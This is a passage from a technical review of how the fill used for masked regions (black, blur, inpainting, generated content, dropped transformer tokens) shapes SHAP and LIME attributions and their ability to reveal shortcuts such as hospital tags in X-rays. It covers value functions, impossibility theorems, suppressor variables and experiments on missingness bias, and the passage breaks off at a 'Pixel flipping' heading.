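Telea's program filled about 15% of an 800 × 600-pixel image in under 3 seconds on an 800 MHz computer, and the time is proportional to the area of the hole. At that speed, filling half of a 224 × 224 image would take about a second, and current computers are much faster. Unlike a blur, though, the fill has to be recomputed for every coalition.

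The main limitation is the size of the hole. Telea reports blurring in holes thicker than 10 to 15 pixels, especially where a sharp edge meets the hole at a shallow angle. SHAP's masks are often much larger. The partition explainer's first cut hides half the image, which leaves a hole 112 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 pixel image. Even a 28 × 28 pixel tile is about twice as thick as the method handles well. The radius also matters, and Telea usually set it between 3 and 10 pixels, but SHAP's image masker has no setting for it.

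SHAP's developers call inpaint_telea "a blurring technique" in their ResNet50 notebook, and a comment in SHAP's other notebook on the same network describes the result as a blurred background. A large hole does look blurred after filling, but the term is misleading about the method. A blur averages the hidden pixels into the fill, while Telea's method does not use them. In the row, the blur gives 128, 138, 148 and Telea's method gives 30, 40, 50. Researchers who write that they "blurred" the masked regions with SHAP may therefore have used either option, so readers need to check which one.

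**The Navier–Stokes method.** The "ns" in "inpaint_ns" stands for Navier–Stokes, after the equations that describe fluid flow. Marcelo Bertalmio, Andrea Bertozzi and Guillermo Sapiro published the method in 2001. According to *Image Inpainting*, a tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, the algorithm continues isophotes (lines of equal brightness) from the visible area into the hole while matching the brightness gradients at the hole's boundary. It then adds colour in a way that keeps the variation in the area small.

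In the fluid analogy, the isophotes are the paths along which the fluid flows. The flow carries a measure of local smoothness, the Laplacian ΔI, which describes how far a pixel's brightness differs from the average around it. In a steady flow without friction, this quantity no longer changes along an isophote:

∇⊥I · ∇(ΔI) = 0,

where ∇⊥I is the brightness gradient turned by 90 degrees, so that it points along the isophote.

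The benefit appears only in two dimensions, because a single row of pixels has no isophotes (lines of equal brightness) to continue. If a tag lies across a rib, for example, the rib's edges enter the hole on one side and leave it on the other, and the method is designed to join them. But it may also create a false edge by joining two unrelated lines that happen to meet the hole in suitable places.

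Telea compared his method with an earlier one by Bertalmio and colleagues that also continues isophotes. The results looked almost the same, but an unoptimised program for the earlier method took 2.5 to 3 minutes, while Telea's took under 3 seconds. OpenCV has its own implementation of the Navier–Stokes method, so these times don't indicate how fast inpaint_ns runs.

Rong and colleagues designed **noisy linear imputation** to produce a fill that is hard to recognise and quick to compute. It treats each hidden pixel as a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. They justify this by the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

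Every hidden pixel contributes one equation. Visible neighbours enter it as known numbers and hidden neighbours as unknowns, so the equations for a hole have to be solved together. In the row, with only left and right neighbours, the equations for the hidden pixels a, b and c are

a = (20 + b)/2, b = (a + c)/2, c = (b + 60)/2,

and the solution is again 30, 40, 50. The full set of eight weights gives the same result if the rows above and below are identical and the mask covers the same three columns in each.

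Hiding half of a 224 × 224 image produces 25,088 equations for each colour channel. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so standard software can solve the sparse system quickly. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a complete evaluation of one attribution method took 33.3 seconds with this fill and 18.0 seconds with a fixed colour.

Finally, the method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, every filled pixel would be exactly the weighted mean of its neighbours, and a network could learn to recognise that. The network that had detected fixed colours almost perfectly made far more mistakes with this fill. But the noise is a crude substitute for texture. Before it is added, every value in the hole lies between the darkest and brightest pixels around it, so a large hole becomes a smooth, slightly grainy surface with no bones or blood vessels.

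### What leaks in from the edge of a mask

Interpolation fills a masked region using only the pixels just outside it. OpenCV's *photo inpaint* page describes the inpainting function as reconstructing the area from pixels near its boundary. If some of those pixels belong to the tag, the fill will contain part of the tag.

Suppose the mask covers only the first two tag pixels in the row. The third still has a brightness of 200, so linear interpolation runs from 20 to 200:

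10, 20, [80, 140], 200, 60, 70.

With the whole tag masked, the same two pixels were 30 and 40. Their combined value is now 150 units higher, compared with 340 units higher in the original image, so the fill has restored about 44% of the brightness added by the hidden part of the tag. In a complete image, visible tissue above and below the hole would usually reduce this share. If half of a letter is visible, the Navier–Stokes method may also extend its strokes into the hole.

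Such masks are common with SHAP because a grid of tiles or a cut by the partition explainer can easily run through a tag, and many coalitions then show one part of the tag and hide the other. Because the fill partly restores the hidden part, revealing that part changes the image less than it should, and its attribution may come out too low. An analyst can avoid this by drawing one region around the entire tag, with a margin of a few pixels. The margin covers any faint halo left by image compression, but it also hides some tissue, so it should be narrow.

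Filling the region with black does not restore anything. With the same partial mask, the pixel values become 10, 20, [0, 0], 200, 60, 70, and the piece of the tag that is still visible has an even sharper edge.

Interpolation also restores shortcuts that vary smoothly across an image. The row's steady increase in brightness survived the masking unchanged because the fill followed the same slope. If the shortcut is a colour tint, or a scanner slightly darkening one side of the image, hiding one tile at a time will barely change it. A map made with this fill could give the shortcut little weight even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

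### Patches from other images

One can also copy the pixels from the same position in a random training image. Blücher and colleagues include this in their comparison of fills. It is a marginal fill, meaning that it ignores the visible regions. The copied patch has natural texture, but its brightness and anatomy may not fit. If the other patient's pixels are 90, 95 and 85, the row becomes 10, 20, [90, 95, 85], 60, 70, with a jump of 70 on the left and 25 on the right. Over the heart, the patch may show the edge of a differently sized heart, cut off at the border of the tile.

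The patch may also contain another tag, as in the earlier example. An analyst can exclude tagged images from the pool, but only if they already suspect the tag.

Copying pixels takes almost no time, but averaging over several random patches requires many more model calls. With 500 coalitions and 20 patches for each, the classifier has to run 10,000 times.

### Generated content

A generative inpainting network learns from many images to fill in missing parts of a picture. Agarwal and Nguyen used one called DeepFill-v1, which takes an image and a mask marking the region to fill. When they masked birds, it usually replaced them with plausible background, leaving no silhouette.

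The generator did much worse at the opposite task, filling in the background when given only the bird. It produced feathers and beaks because it had not been trained to generate a background from an object. This matters for SHAP because many coalitions show only a small part of the image, so the generator has to fill in most of it.

Generated content can also restore the shortcut that the mask was meant to remove. If a generator was trained on X-rays in which tags and enlarged hearts occur together, it may add a tag to the masked corner whenever a large heart is visible. The result would look natural, so someone checking the masked copies by eye might not notice the error.

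DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds to fill an image of 512 × 512 pixels on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on ordinary processors. Filling 500 masked copies would therefore take 100 seconds or 12.5 minutes, plus the time for the classifier. Medical images would usually need a generator trained on similar images, which adds a lot of work at the start. Blücher and colleagues used a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts with noise in the hole and removes it in many small steps, guided by the visible pixels. Its completions fit the surroundings better, but each one requires many runs of the generator. The same hole can be filled in several ways, so the analyst may again need to average over more than one completion.

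### Dropping the patch tokens of a vision transformer

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill, because the analyst can delete the hidden patches instead. The model turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. Later layers combine information across tokens and work with any number of them. The analyst has to delete the hidden patches' tokens before the first of these layers, because afterwards the other tokens contain information from the hidden patches.

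Deleting a patch's token removes all of the patch's content and adds no colour, seam or invented tissue. It also saves computation. With 98 of 196 tokens left, each layer compares 9,604 token pairs instead of 38,416.

However, the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the network can use the arrangement of the gaps. A transformer that has only processed complete images may also respond oddly to a small set of tokens, which is why Covert and colleagues first adapted theirs to missing patches. The masked regions must also match the transformer's patch grid. If a 224 × 224 image is divided into a 14 × 14 grid, each patch is 16 × 16 pixels, and removing a tag that covers only part of a patch also removes the tissue in the rest of it.

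### The fills side by side

| Fill | Removes | Leaves | Adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | All content of the region | Outline; markers of the same colour | Hard edges | Almost none |
| Blur | Letters and fine detail | Brightness, colour, broad shapes | Out-of-focus patch | One blurred copy per image |
| Telea | Small marks that the mask fully covers | Smooth gradients; parts of marks cut by the mask | Smears in large holes | One pass over the hole per coalition |
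| Navier–Stokes | Small marks that the mask fully covers | Lines that run into the hole | Continued edges, sometimes false | One calculation per coalition |
| Noisy linear | Small marks that the mask fully covers | Smooth gradients; parts of marks cut by the mask | Smooth, grainy surface | One sparse system per coalition and colour |
| Patch from another image | The original content | Markers common in the other images | Seams, mismatched anatomy | Cheap to copy, but many model calls |
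| Generative inpainting | Objects, if enough background is visible | Anything the generator can infer | Invented content | One or many generator runs per coalition |
| Dropped tokens | All content of the patches | Positions of the gaps | No pixels, but an unusually small input | Less than a normal model call |

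## What the mathematics says about the choice of fill

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) provides a common framework for comparing the exact Shapley values that different fills produce. It describes 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, by three choices: how the method removes features (the fill), which output it tracks, and how it summarises the effects.

One definition of removing a region requires that its original content can no longer affect the output. A blur does not meet this requirement, and neither does the image's mean colour if the mean includes the hidden region. A fixed colour, an interpolation and a patch from another image all meet it.

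### Three value functions

Let x be the image, S the coalition of visible regions, x_S their content and f the classifier's output. Most fills correspond to one of three value functions:

| Value function | v(S) | What an analyst learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, r), with fixed content r in the hidden regions | How the output differs from the output on the chosen fixed content |
| Marginal | Average of f(x_S, X), with hidden regions taken from random other images | How the output changes when random content replaces a region |
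| Conditional | Average of f(X) over images whose visible regions match x_S | How much seeing a region changes the output one should expect |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the baseline version as a special case of the marginal one, with a single reference image instead of many. Researchers often call both versions "interventional" because each replaces a region without regard to the rest of the image, as an experimenter would.

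Marginal and conditional values agree when the regions are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then assumed independence, which turns it into the marginal average. If the model is also linear, replacing the random images with their mean, which is a baseline, gives the same values. But a shortcut exists only because a tag and a diagnosis occur together, so independence fails in the cases an analyst wants to find.

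Generative inpainting approximates the conditional value function, and each completion is one random sample. Interpolation fills the hidden region with a single smooth estimate. Dropping a transformer's tokens also gives conditional values if the developer first trains the network on incomplete images. Covert and colleagues proved that a model trained perfectly in this way outputs the conditional average. Dropping tokens is therefore not neutral, even though it uses no fill.

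### Why a region that matches the baseline gets zero

Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the regions' brightness:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

With a baseline r, revealing region i changes its brightness from rᵢ to xᵢ and the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). The change is the same whichever other regions are visible, so the average over all orders is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ),

or attribution = weight × (value − baseline).

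For example, suppose a tag has a brightness of 200 and a weight of 0.02. Its attribution is 4.0 with a black baseline of 0, 1.8 with a grey baseline of 110, zero with a baseline of 200, and −1.1 with a white baseline of 255, even though the classifier responds to the tag's brightness in the same way in each case.

With a marginal fill, the region's average brightness in the data replaces rᵢ. A tag of average brightness would then get a SHAP value of zero in this linear model, even though individual replacement patches are brighter or darker than the tag.

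A region identical to its baseline, like the black bar under a black fill, gets a SHAP value of zero for any classifier. Lundberg and Lee made this an explicit requirement, called missingness. A zero on a baseline map can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the region or that the region matches the fill.

### A classifier that reads only the tag

Now suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an X-ray has a tag and 0 otherwise, whatever the heart looks like. Half of the X-rays have a tag, half show an enlarged heart, and 90% of those with an enlarged heart have a tag. The X-ray we want to explain has both, so the classifier outputs 1.

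| Fill | v(none) | v(tag) | v(heart) | v(both) | Tag's value | Heart's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-free baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Two regions can be added in only two orders, so each region's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions. With the conditional fill, the tag gets ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3 and the heart gets ½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2.

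The tag-free baseline gives the tag a value of 1, which is how much the output falls when someone removes the tag. The marginal fill gives it only 0.5 because half of the replacement patches contain a tag. If a share p of images had the tag, its marginal value would be 1 − p. A tag on 95% of images would get 0.05, even though the classifier depends on it completely.

With the conditional fill, the heart has a SHAP value of 0.2, although changing the heart cannot affect the output. The value is not zero because the heart helps predict whether the X-ray has a tag.

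This effect grows with the correlation. If a share q of the enlarged hearts have a tag, the tag gets 0.75 − q/2 and the heart gets q/2 − 0.25. At q = 1, both get 0.25. Both regions would also get 0.25 for a sound classifier that read only the heart. When the tag matches the diagnosis perfectly, conditional values therefore cannot show whether a classifier uses the shortcut.

X-rays on which the tag and the diagnosis disagree are more informative. With q at 0.9 again, consider an enlarged heart without a tag. The conditional SHAP values are −0.7 for the empty corner and 0.2 for the heart if the classifier reads only the tag, and −0.2 and 0.7 if it reads only the heart. Conditional values can therefore help distinguish the two classifiers if the analyst has such images, but the training data contains none when the shortcut is perfect.

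### Two shortcuts that a fill can hide

Some cameras leave the corners of an image black. Suppose one class comes mostly from such a camera, and the classifier outputs 1 for dark corners and 0 otherwise. If the fill is black, hiding the dark corners doesn't change the output, so their SHAP values are zero. The other regions also get zero because the classifier ignores them. The whole map is therefore blank, and its values sum to v(all) − v(none) = 1 − 1 = 0.

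With a black fill, the shortcut does show up in the SHAP values for images with bright corners. The classifier outputs 0 for such an image and 1 for its fully black copy, so the corners' SHAP values sum to −1. With a white fill, dark corners get a total of +1, while bright corners get 0 because they already count as "not dark". An analyst who examines only correctly classified images from the dark-cornered class could therefore miss the shortcut with a black fill and find it with a white one.

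**Smooth backgrounds.** Suppose photographs of one class have a plain wall in the background and those of the other class have foliage. The classifier outputs 1 if the standard deviation of the background's brightness is below 5. An interpolation fill produces smooth content, which we can assume always stays below this threshold. Hiding the plain wall then replaces one smooth surface with another:

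v(S with the background) = v(S) = 1 for every S.

The background's SHAP value is zero. When the whole image is hidden, there are no visible pixels to interpolate from, but filling it with a uniform colour would also be smooth. For a photograph with foliage, hiding the background raises the output from 0 to 1, so the background's SHAP value is −1.

A fixed colour also misses the shortcut here, since it has no texture. A patch of foliage from another photograph would reveal it. In both examples, the fill recreates the feature that the classifier relies on, so an analyst who suspects a particular shortcut needs a fill without that feature.

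### The dispute over conditional values

Frye and colleagues defend conditional values because they average only over content that could plausibly occur with the visible regions. Other fills make the classifier extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data, such as an X-ray with a black square over the heart. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk models, similarly argue that unnatural combinations of inputs produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

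The problem can affect the heart in the example too. Suppose a trained network reads only the tag on natural X-rays but outputs 0.2 whenever the heart region is black. With a black, tag-free baseline, v is 0.2 with nothing visible, 0.2 with only the tag, 0 with only the heart and 1 with both. The tag's Shapley value is then 0.5 and the heart's is 0.3. This baseline gives the heart even more credit than the conditional fill did, although the network never uses the heart on natural X-rays.

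Someone could also exploit this. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey summarise, showed that a model can discriminate on real data and still get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP. The model only has to behave differently on the unnatural inputs these methods create.

Covert and colleagues argue from probability that if f estimates the probability of a diagnosis given the whole image, v(S) should estimate it given only the visible part. For the two estimates to be consistent, v(S) must equal the average of f over images that share that visible part. In the example, 90% of X-rays with an enlarged heart have a tag, so the average output given an enlarged heart is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, whereas the marginal fill gives 0.5.

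For a given data distribution, the conditional average is provably the only value function that matches f on complete images and is consistent with the laws of probability. A fixed baseline is also consistent with these laws, but for an imaginary distribution in which every image has the baseline's content. The proof establishes what output one should expect from the classifier after seeing part of an image, but not which part the classifier uses.

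Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommend interventional values for almost all purposes. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the baseline version because it gives no credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly proved that interventional methods in general give such features no credit, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recounts. Their proof covers features that have no effect on the model's output for any input, natural or not, which will rarely be true of a region in a trained network. The black-square example therefore does not contradict it.

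Defenders of conditional values can reply that crediting an unused feature is sometimes useful. Adler and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, want audits to detect indirect influence. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a patient's sex, even if the classifier receives only an X-ray and infers sex from the anatomy.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice between conditional and interventional values a "catch-22", because conditional values require a model of how the features are related and interventional values require off-distribution inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes two proposed ways to stop conditional values from crediting features the model doesn't use. One gives all the credit to a feature that is known to determine another, and the other replaces the conditional distribution with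 one that describes interventions. Both require knowing the causal structure behind the data. The paper proposes a third method, which credits groups of features and doesn't require this knowledge.

For finding shortcuts, the critics of conditional values have the stronger argument. The goal is to find which features the classifier relies on, but conditional values shift credit from a shortcut to the medical signs that accompany it. This makes a classifier that uses only the tag appear to use those signs too. The objection to off-distribution inputs is still serious for SHAP, however, because many coalitions mask most of the image. It matters much less for a single comparison in which ordinary background replaces a small tag.

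Readers need to know which side an analyst has taken. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without its value function "an underdetermined quantity". A value of 0.2 for the heart, for instance, could come from a classifier that uses the heart slightly or from one that never uses it. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist asks researchers to state the value function and the baseline. They count dependence on the baseline as a flaw only when researchers fail to name their baseline or present their result as the only correct one.

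### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked how much an attribution reveals about a model's response to changes in a feature. Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. *Completeness* is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values. *Linearity*, as they define it, means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function, value and baseline values.

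SHAP has both properties with a fixed baseline or a marginal fill. With conditional values, it fails the linearity condition. The classifier that reads only the tag is a sum in which the heart's function is always zero, yet the heart gets an attribution of 0.2. SHAP also fails the condition with interpolation, because a region's fill depends on its neighbours. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to these two fills, but that is because they let one region's attribution depend on another region's content.

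In the theorem, a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities: the output stays the same when the feature changes by up to δ, or it changes by at least ε. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that responds, and specificity is the probability of recognising one that does not, each for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

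Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "it responds" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better combination of the two than this kind of guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a region has a brightness of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1. Model A outputs 0.8 for every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6. Model B's output rises from 0.6 to 1.0 over the same range and is 0.8 at 0.5. Both models output 0.2 at the baseline, so the attribution is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both, although only B responds to small changes in brightness. If both models output 0.8 at the baseline instead, both attributions are zero, although B still responds to small changes.

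The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the image with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks with standard ReLU units, the kind in the DeepLIFT example, are flexible enough, but linear models are not, because their behaviour near the baseline determines their behaviour everywhere.

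The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues gives a worst-case limit on what a user can infer from an attribution, so it does not show that SHAP performs no better than chance on the networks people normally train. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for the model's local response in 25% to 50% of cases.

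The theorem also concerns limited changes around the current value, whereas removing a tag can be a large change, all the way to the baseline. One term in the tag's Shapley value is the difference between the model's output on the X-ray and its output on the copy without the tag. The theorem does not make this comparison meaningless, but the Shapley value can still mislead because it averages the comparison with others in which most of the image is hidden.

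In experiments published with the theorems in 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections. For images, they sampled individual pixels, changed each by up to 10% of its range, and tested whether attributions identified the pixels with the largest effects. SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all did about as well as random guessing. A tag covers many pixels and has a much larger effect than one slightly altered pixel, so these results are weak evidence about attributions to whole regions.

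More recent evidence comparing value functions comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight versions of Shapley values on five tabular datasets about financial and other risks. No version was best on every measure. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, no version made people's decisions more accurate, although seeing explanations made people more confident. The study had no planted shortcuts, so it does not show which version would be best at finding them.

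Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model's response directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. A test with n random changes then never accuses a model that does not respond, and detects one that does with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five model calls give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of calls needed rises quickly when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, a detection rate above 90% takes an estimated total of about 20,000 calls. An analyst who already suspects a tag, and only wants to compare the model's output with and without it, needs two calls per image.

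### Suppressor variables

A classifier can also rely on a suppressor variable, which is neither a shortcut nor a sign of the disease. A suppressor variable has no statistical association with the label, but a good model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

Suppose a disease makes the heart region of an X-ray brighter by 20 units. The exposure also varies, making the whole image 10 units brighter or darker, equally often and regardless of the disease. Half of the patients are sick:

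heart = 100 + 20 (if sick) + exposure,

corner = 30 + exposure.

The formula f = (heart − corner − 70) / 20 gives 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. It needs the corner, although the corner's brightness alone gives no information about who is sick.

Suppose a sick patient's X-ray is 10 units too dark, so the heart region has a brightness of 110 and the corner 20. The averages over all patients are 110 and 30. With the average image as the baseline, the linear formula gives the heart 0.05 × (110 − 110) = 0 and the corner −0.05 × (20 − 30) = 0.5. The map highlights only the corner, as it might for a hospital tag. The attribution correctly shows that the classifier relies on the corner, but it would be wrong to call the corner a shortcut.

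*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) and *cc-Shapley* (2026) explain suppressors using the idea of a collider, a variable with two causes. In the X-ray example, the heart region's brightness is a collider because it depends on both the disease and the exposure. Among X-rays with a heart brightness of 110, a corner brightness of 20 means the patient is sick and 40 means the patient is healthy. Across all X-rays, corner brightness and disease are not associated. *cc-Shapley* uses knowledge of the causal structure to change the attributions. It also warns that a negative value does not identify a suppressor, because some features really do lower the outcome.

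Conditional values do not solve the problem. For this patient, the average output is 1 when both the heart and the corner are visible and 0.5 otherwise, so each region gets a value of 0.25. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives a similar result for a linear model with two correlated features.

The same paper reports that the suppressor gets zero if the value function is R², the share of the label's variance that the features explain. That result depends on the method used to calculate R² for each coalition. If an analyst fits a new linear regression for each coalition, R² in the X-ray example is 0 for the corner alone, 0.5 for the heart alone and 1 for both, so the corner gets ½(0 + 0.5) = 0.25.

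An analyst can distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut more directly by grouping the X-rays by the brightness of the corner. Here, half of the patients in each group are sick, whereas with a shortcut the proportions would differ. The classifier's reliance on the corner can still cause errors elsewhere. If another hospital's software blacks out the corners, the same patient gets (110 − 0 − 70) / 20 = 2, and a healthy patient with the same exposure gets 1, the score that used to mean "sick".

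## Experiments that change the fill and keep the classifier

The Shapley values of a classifier that uses only a tag are simple enough to work out by hand, and they change a great deal with the fill. To test whether this also happens in trained networks, researchers keep the network and the images fixed and change only what fills the masked regions. Most of the experiments described here date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks trained on ImageNet. Several tested LIME or simpler methods instead of SHAP, but these methods also mask regions, so they require the same choice of fill.

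### What networks do with masked images

A network assigns a class to a photograph even if half of it is black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that the black patches themselves bias its predictions towards particular classes. They call this missingness bias.

"Missingness Bias in Model Debugging" divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and removed them step by step. Patches were painted black for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and dropped as tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. With half of each photograph black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter black, its changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and those that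 changed were usually still related to the image. In one example, the ResNet classified a partly masked flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while the transformer classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

Losing important content does not explain this, because the ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Since the comparison changes both the network and the fill, Jain and colleagues also ran the transformer with black patches. It showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further, so both the network and the fill affect it.

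Other fills did not help the ResNet much. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to those with black. A blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise the class of a completely blurred photograph.

In another experiment, which is close to a search for shortcuts, Jain and colleagues trained networks to list the objects in 21,634 photographs of people from MS-COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. They then masked the people, using black patches for the ResNet and dropped tokens for the transformer, and checked whether the networks still listed the same other objects. The ResNet changed its list more often. It may use people as a cue for, say, skateboards, or the black patches may have caused the change. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

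Agarwal and Nguyen had seen a similar bias in 2020 with LIME's grey fill. They recorded the classifier's top class for each of 100,000 masked copies of 200 photographs. About 20.5% of the copies were assigned to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have given those three 0.3%. With generated content in the same masked regions, the top classes were spread almost evenly.

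They also tested how well each fill removes an object by masking the bird in 1,000 photographs and classifying the results with another network, Inception-v3. It was right on 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with random noise. Low accuracy alone does not make a fill good. Noise gave the lowest accuracy even though the bird's outline remained visible, probably because noise disturbs the network as well as hiding the bird.

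### Networks that have learned to cope with gaps

Training can reduce missingness bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, it kept its original predictions with many more patches missing. The transformer behaved about the same with and without this training, so they concluded that transformers do not need it if the analyst drops tokens.

Covert and colleagues, also in 2022, reached a different conclusion for a larger transformer, ViT-Base. They removed random patches in several ways, including dropping them from the network's attention, setting them to zero and replacing them with random patches from other images. They measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the complete image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods kept the predictions close to the originals. With more missing, the predictions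 of networks without extra training moved further away, and networks trained on incomplete images stayed closest.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class, but a network's probabilities can shift considerably before the top class changes. SHAP uses the probabilities or scores, and many of its coalitions hide most of the image, so Covert and colleagues' result is more relevant to SHAP.

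They also found that training with zeros worked about as well as training with dropped patches. The choice of fill seems to matter little once a network has learned to handle it. But the analyst is then explaining the adapted network, which may not rely on the same features as the original. The adapted network can also infer a hidden tag from a visible heart, a weakness it shares with conditional values.

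A network can acquire this tolerance by accident. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of which was trained with a newer procedure that heavily alters the training images. With the dataset's mean colour as the fill, only this version still confidently predicted the right class for heavily masked photographs. Both networks received the same unnatural images, so a person could not have predicted this difference by looking at them.

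Blücher and colleagues also compared dropping masked tokens with filling the masked regions using a diffusion model, in the transformer from Jain and colleagues' study. Both methods produced similar probabilities and similar activity inside the network, so the diffusion model is a reasonable substitute for dropping tokens in networks that need a complete image. Both can preserve evidence that the visible regions imply, so their similarity does not show that either method is good at exposing shortcuts.

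### How far the attributions move

In 2020, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee studied the choice of baseline for integrated gradients. This method moves from a baseline image to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel at each step. Jain and colleagues report that Sturmfels and colleagues found the attribution maps quite sensitive to the baseline's colour. Blücher and colleagues list rules for choosing the baseline proposed by Izzo, Shi, Ren and their respective colleagues. A rule makes the maps reproducible, but a region that matches the prescribed value still gets no attribution.

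Jain and colleagues directly measured how much LIME maps disagree across eight fill colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). For each of the 10,000 photographs, they computed one map per colour and compared the k highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. For the ResNet, the lists from different colours agreed only slightly better than random lists.

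That is strong evidence that the fill can change a map almost completely, but the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Few analysts would fill an image with magenta, and maps made with black and grey may agree better than the average pair. LIME's own noise may also contribute, since it estimated 196 coefficients from only 1,000 masked copies. The maps might have been steadier with less grey and fewer regions per image.

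Agarwal and Nguyen give an example in which the fill determines whether the background looks like a shortcut. A ResNet-50 recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. When they greyed out the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. With a generated background, it was 0.898. The drop with grey could mean that the network needs the background, or that the grey itself disrupted the prediction. The high probability with a generated background could mean that the network hardly needs the original one, or that the generator added a new railway scene around the car, which would hide any reliance on such scenes.

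The same pattern held on average. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53 × 53 pixel square across 1,000 photographs and recorded how much the probability changed when the square was outside the object's bounding box. The average change was 0.09 with a grey square and 0.04 with generated content, so the surroundings received about twice as much weight with grey.

They then tested whether generated content improved three attribution methods, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. The first slides a grey square over the image, the second is LIME, and the third, MP2, blurs a growing set of pixels until the class probability falls to chance. The localisation error is the share of images where a box around the brightest part of the map does not match the object well. The deletion score is the average probability as pixels disappear in order of their attribution.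 Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Fill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | Grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding square | Generated | 39.0% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME | Grey | 28.1% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME | Generated | 26.6% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| MP2 | Blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| MP2 | Generated | 24.0% | 0.131 | 0.187 |

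Localisation error is lower for maps that show the object, so the deletion scores are more useful for finding shortcuts. The deletion scores improved for all three methods, even though the test set pixels to zero, which did not favour maps made with generated content. On the scenes, the sliding grey square did worse than a random map, which scored 0.215.

Generated content also made LIME more repeatable. Agarwal and Nguyen computed five maps per photograph, each from a new random set of 500 masked copies, and the maps differed more from each other with grey fill than with generated content. They suggest that the classifier gives many grey copies a probability near zero whatever is hidden, so those copies give LIME little information. For photographs of birds and other medium-sized objects, however, grey fill was often more repeatable.

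### Pixel flipping

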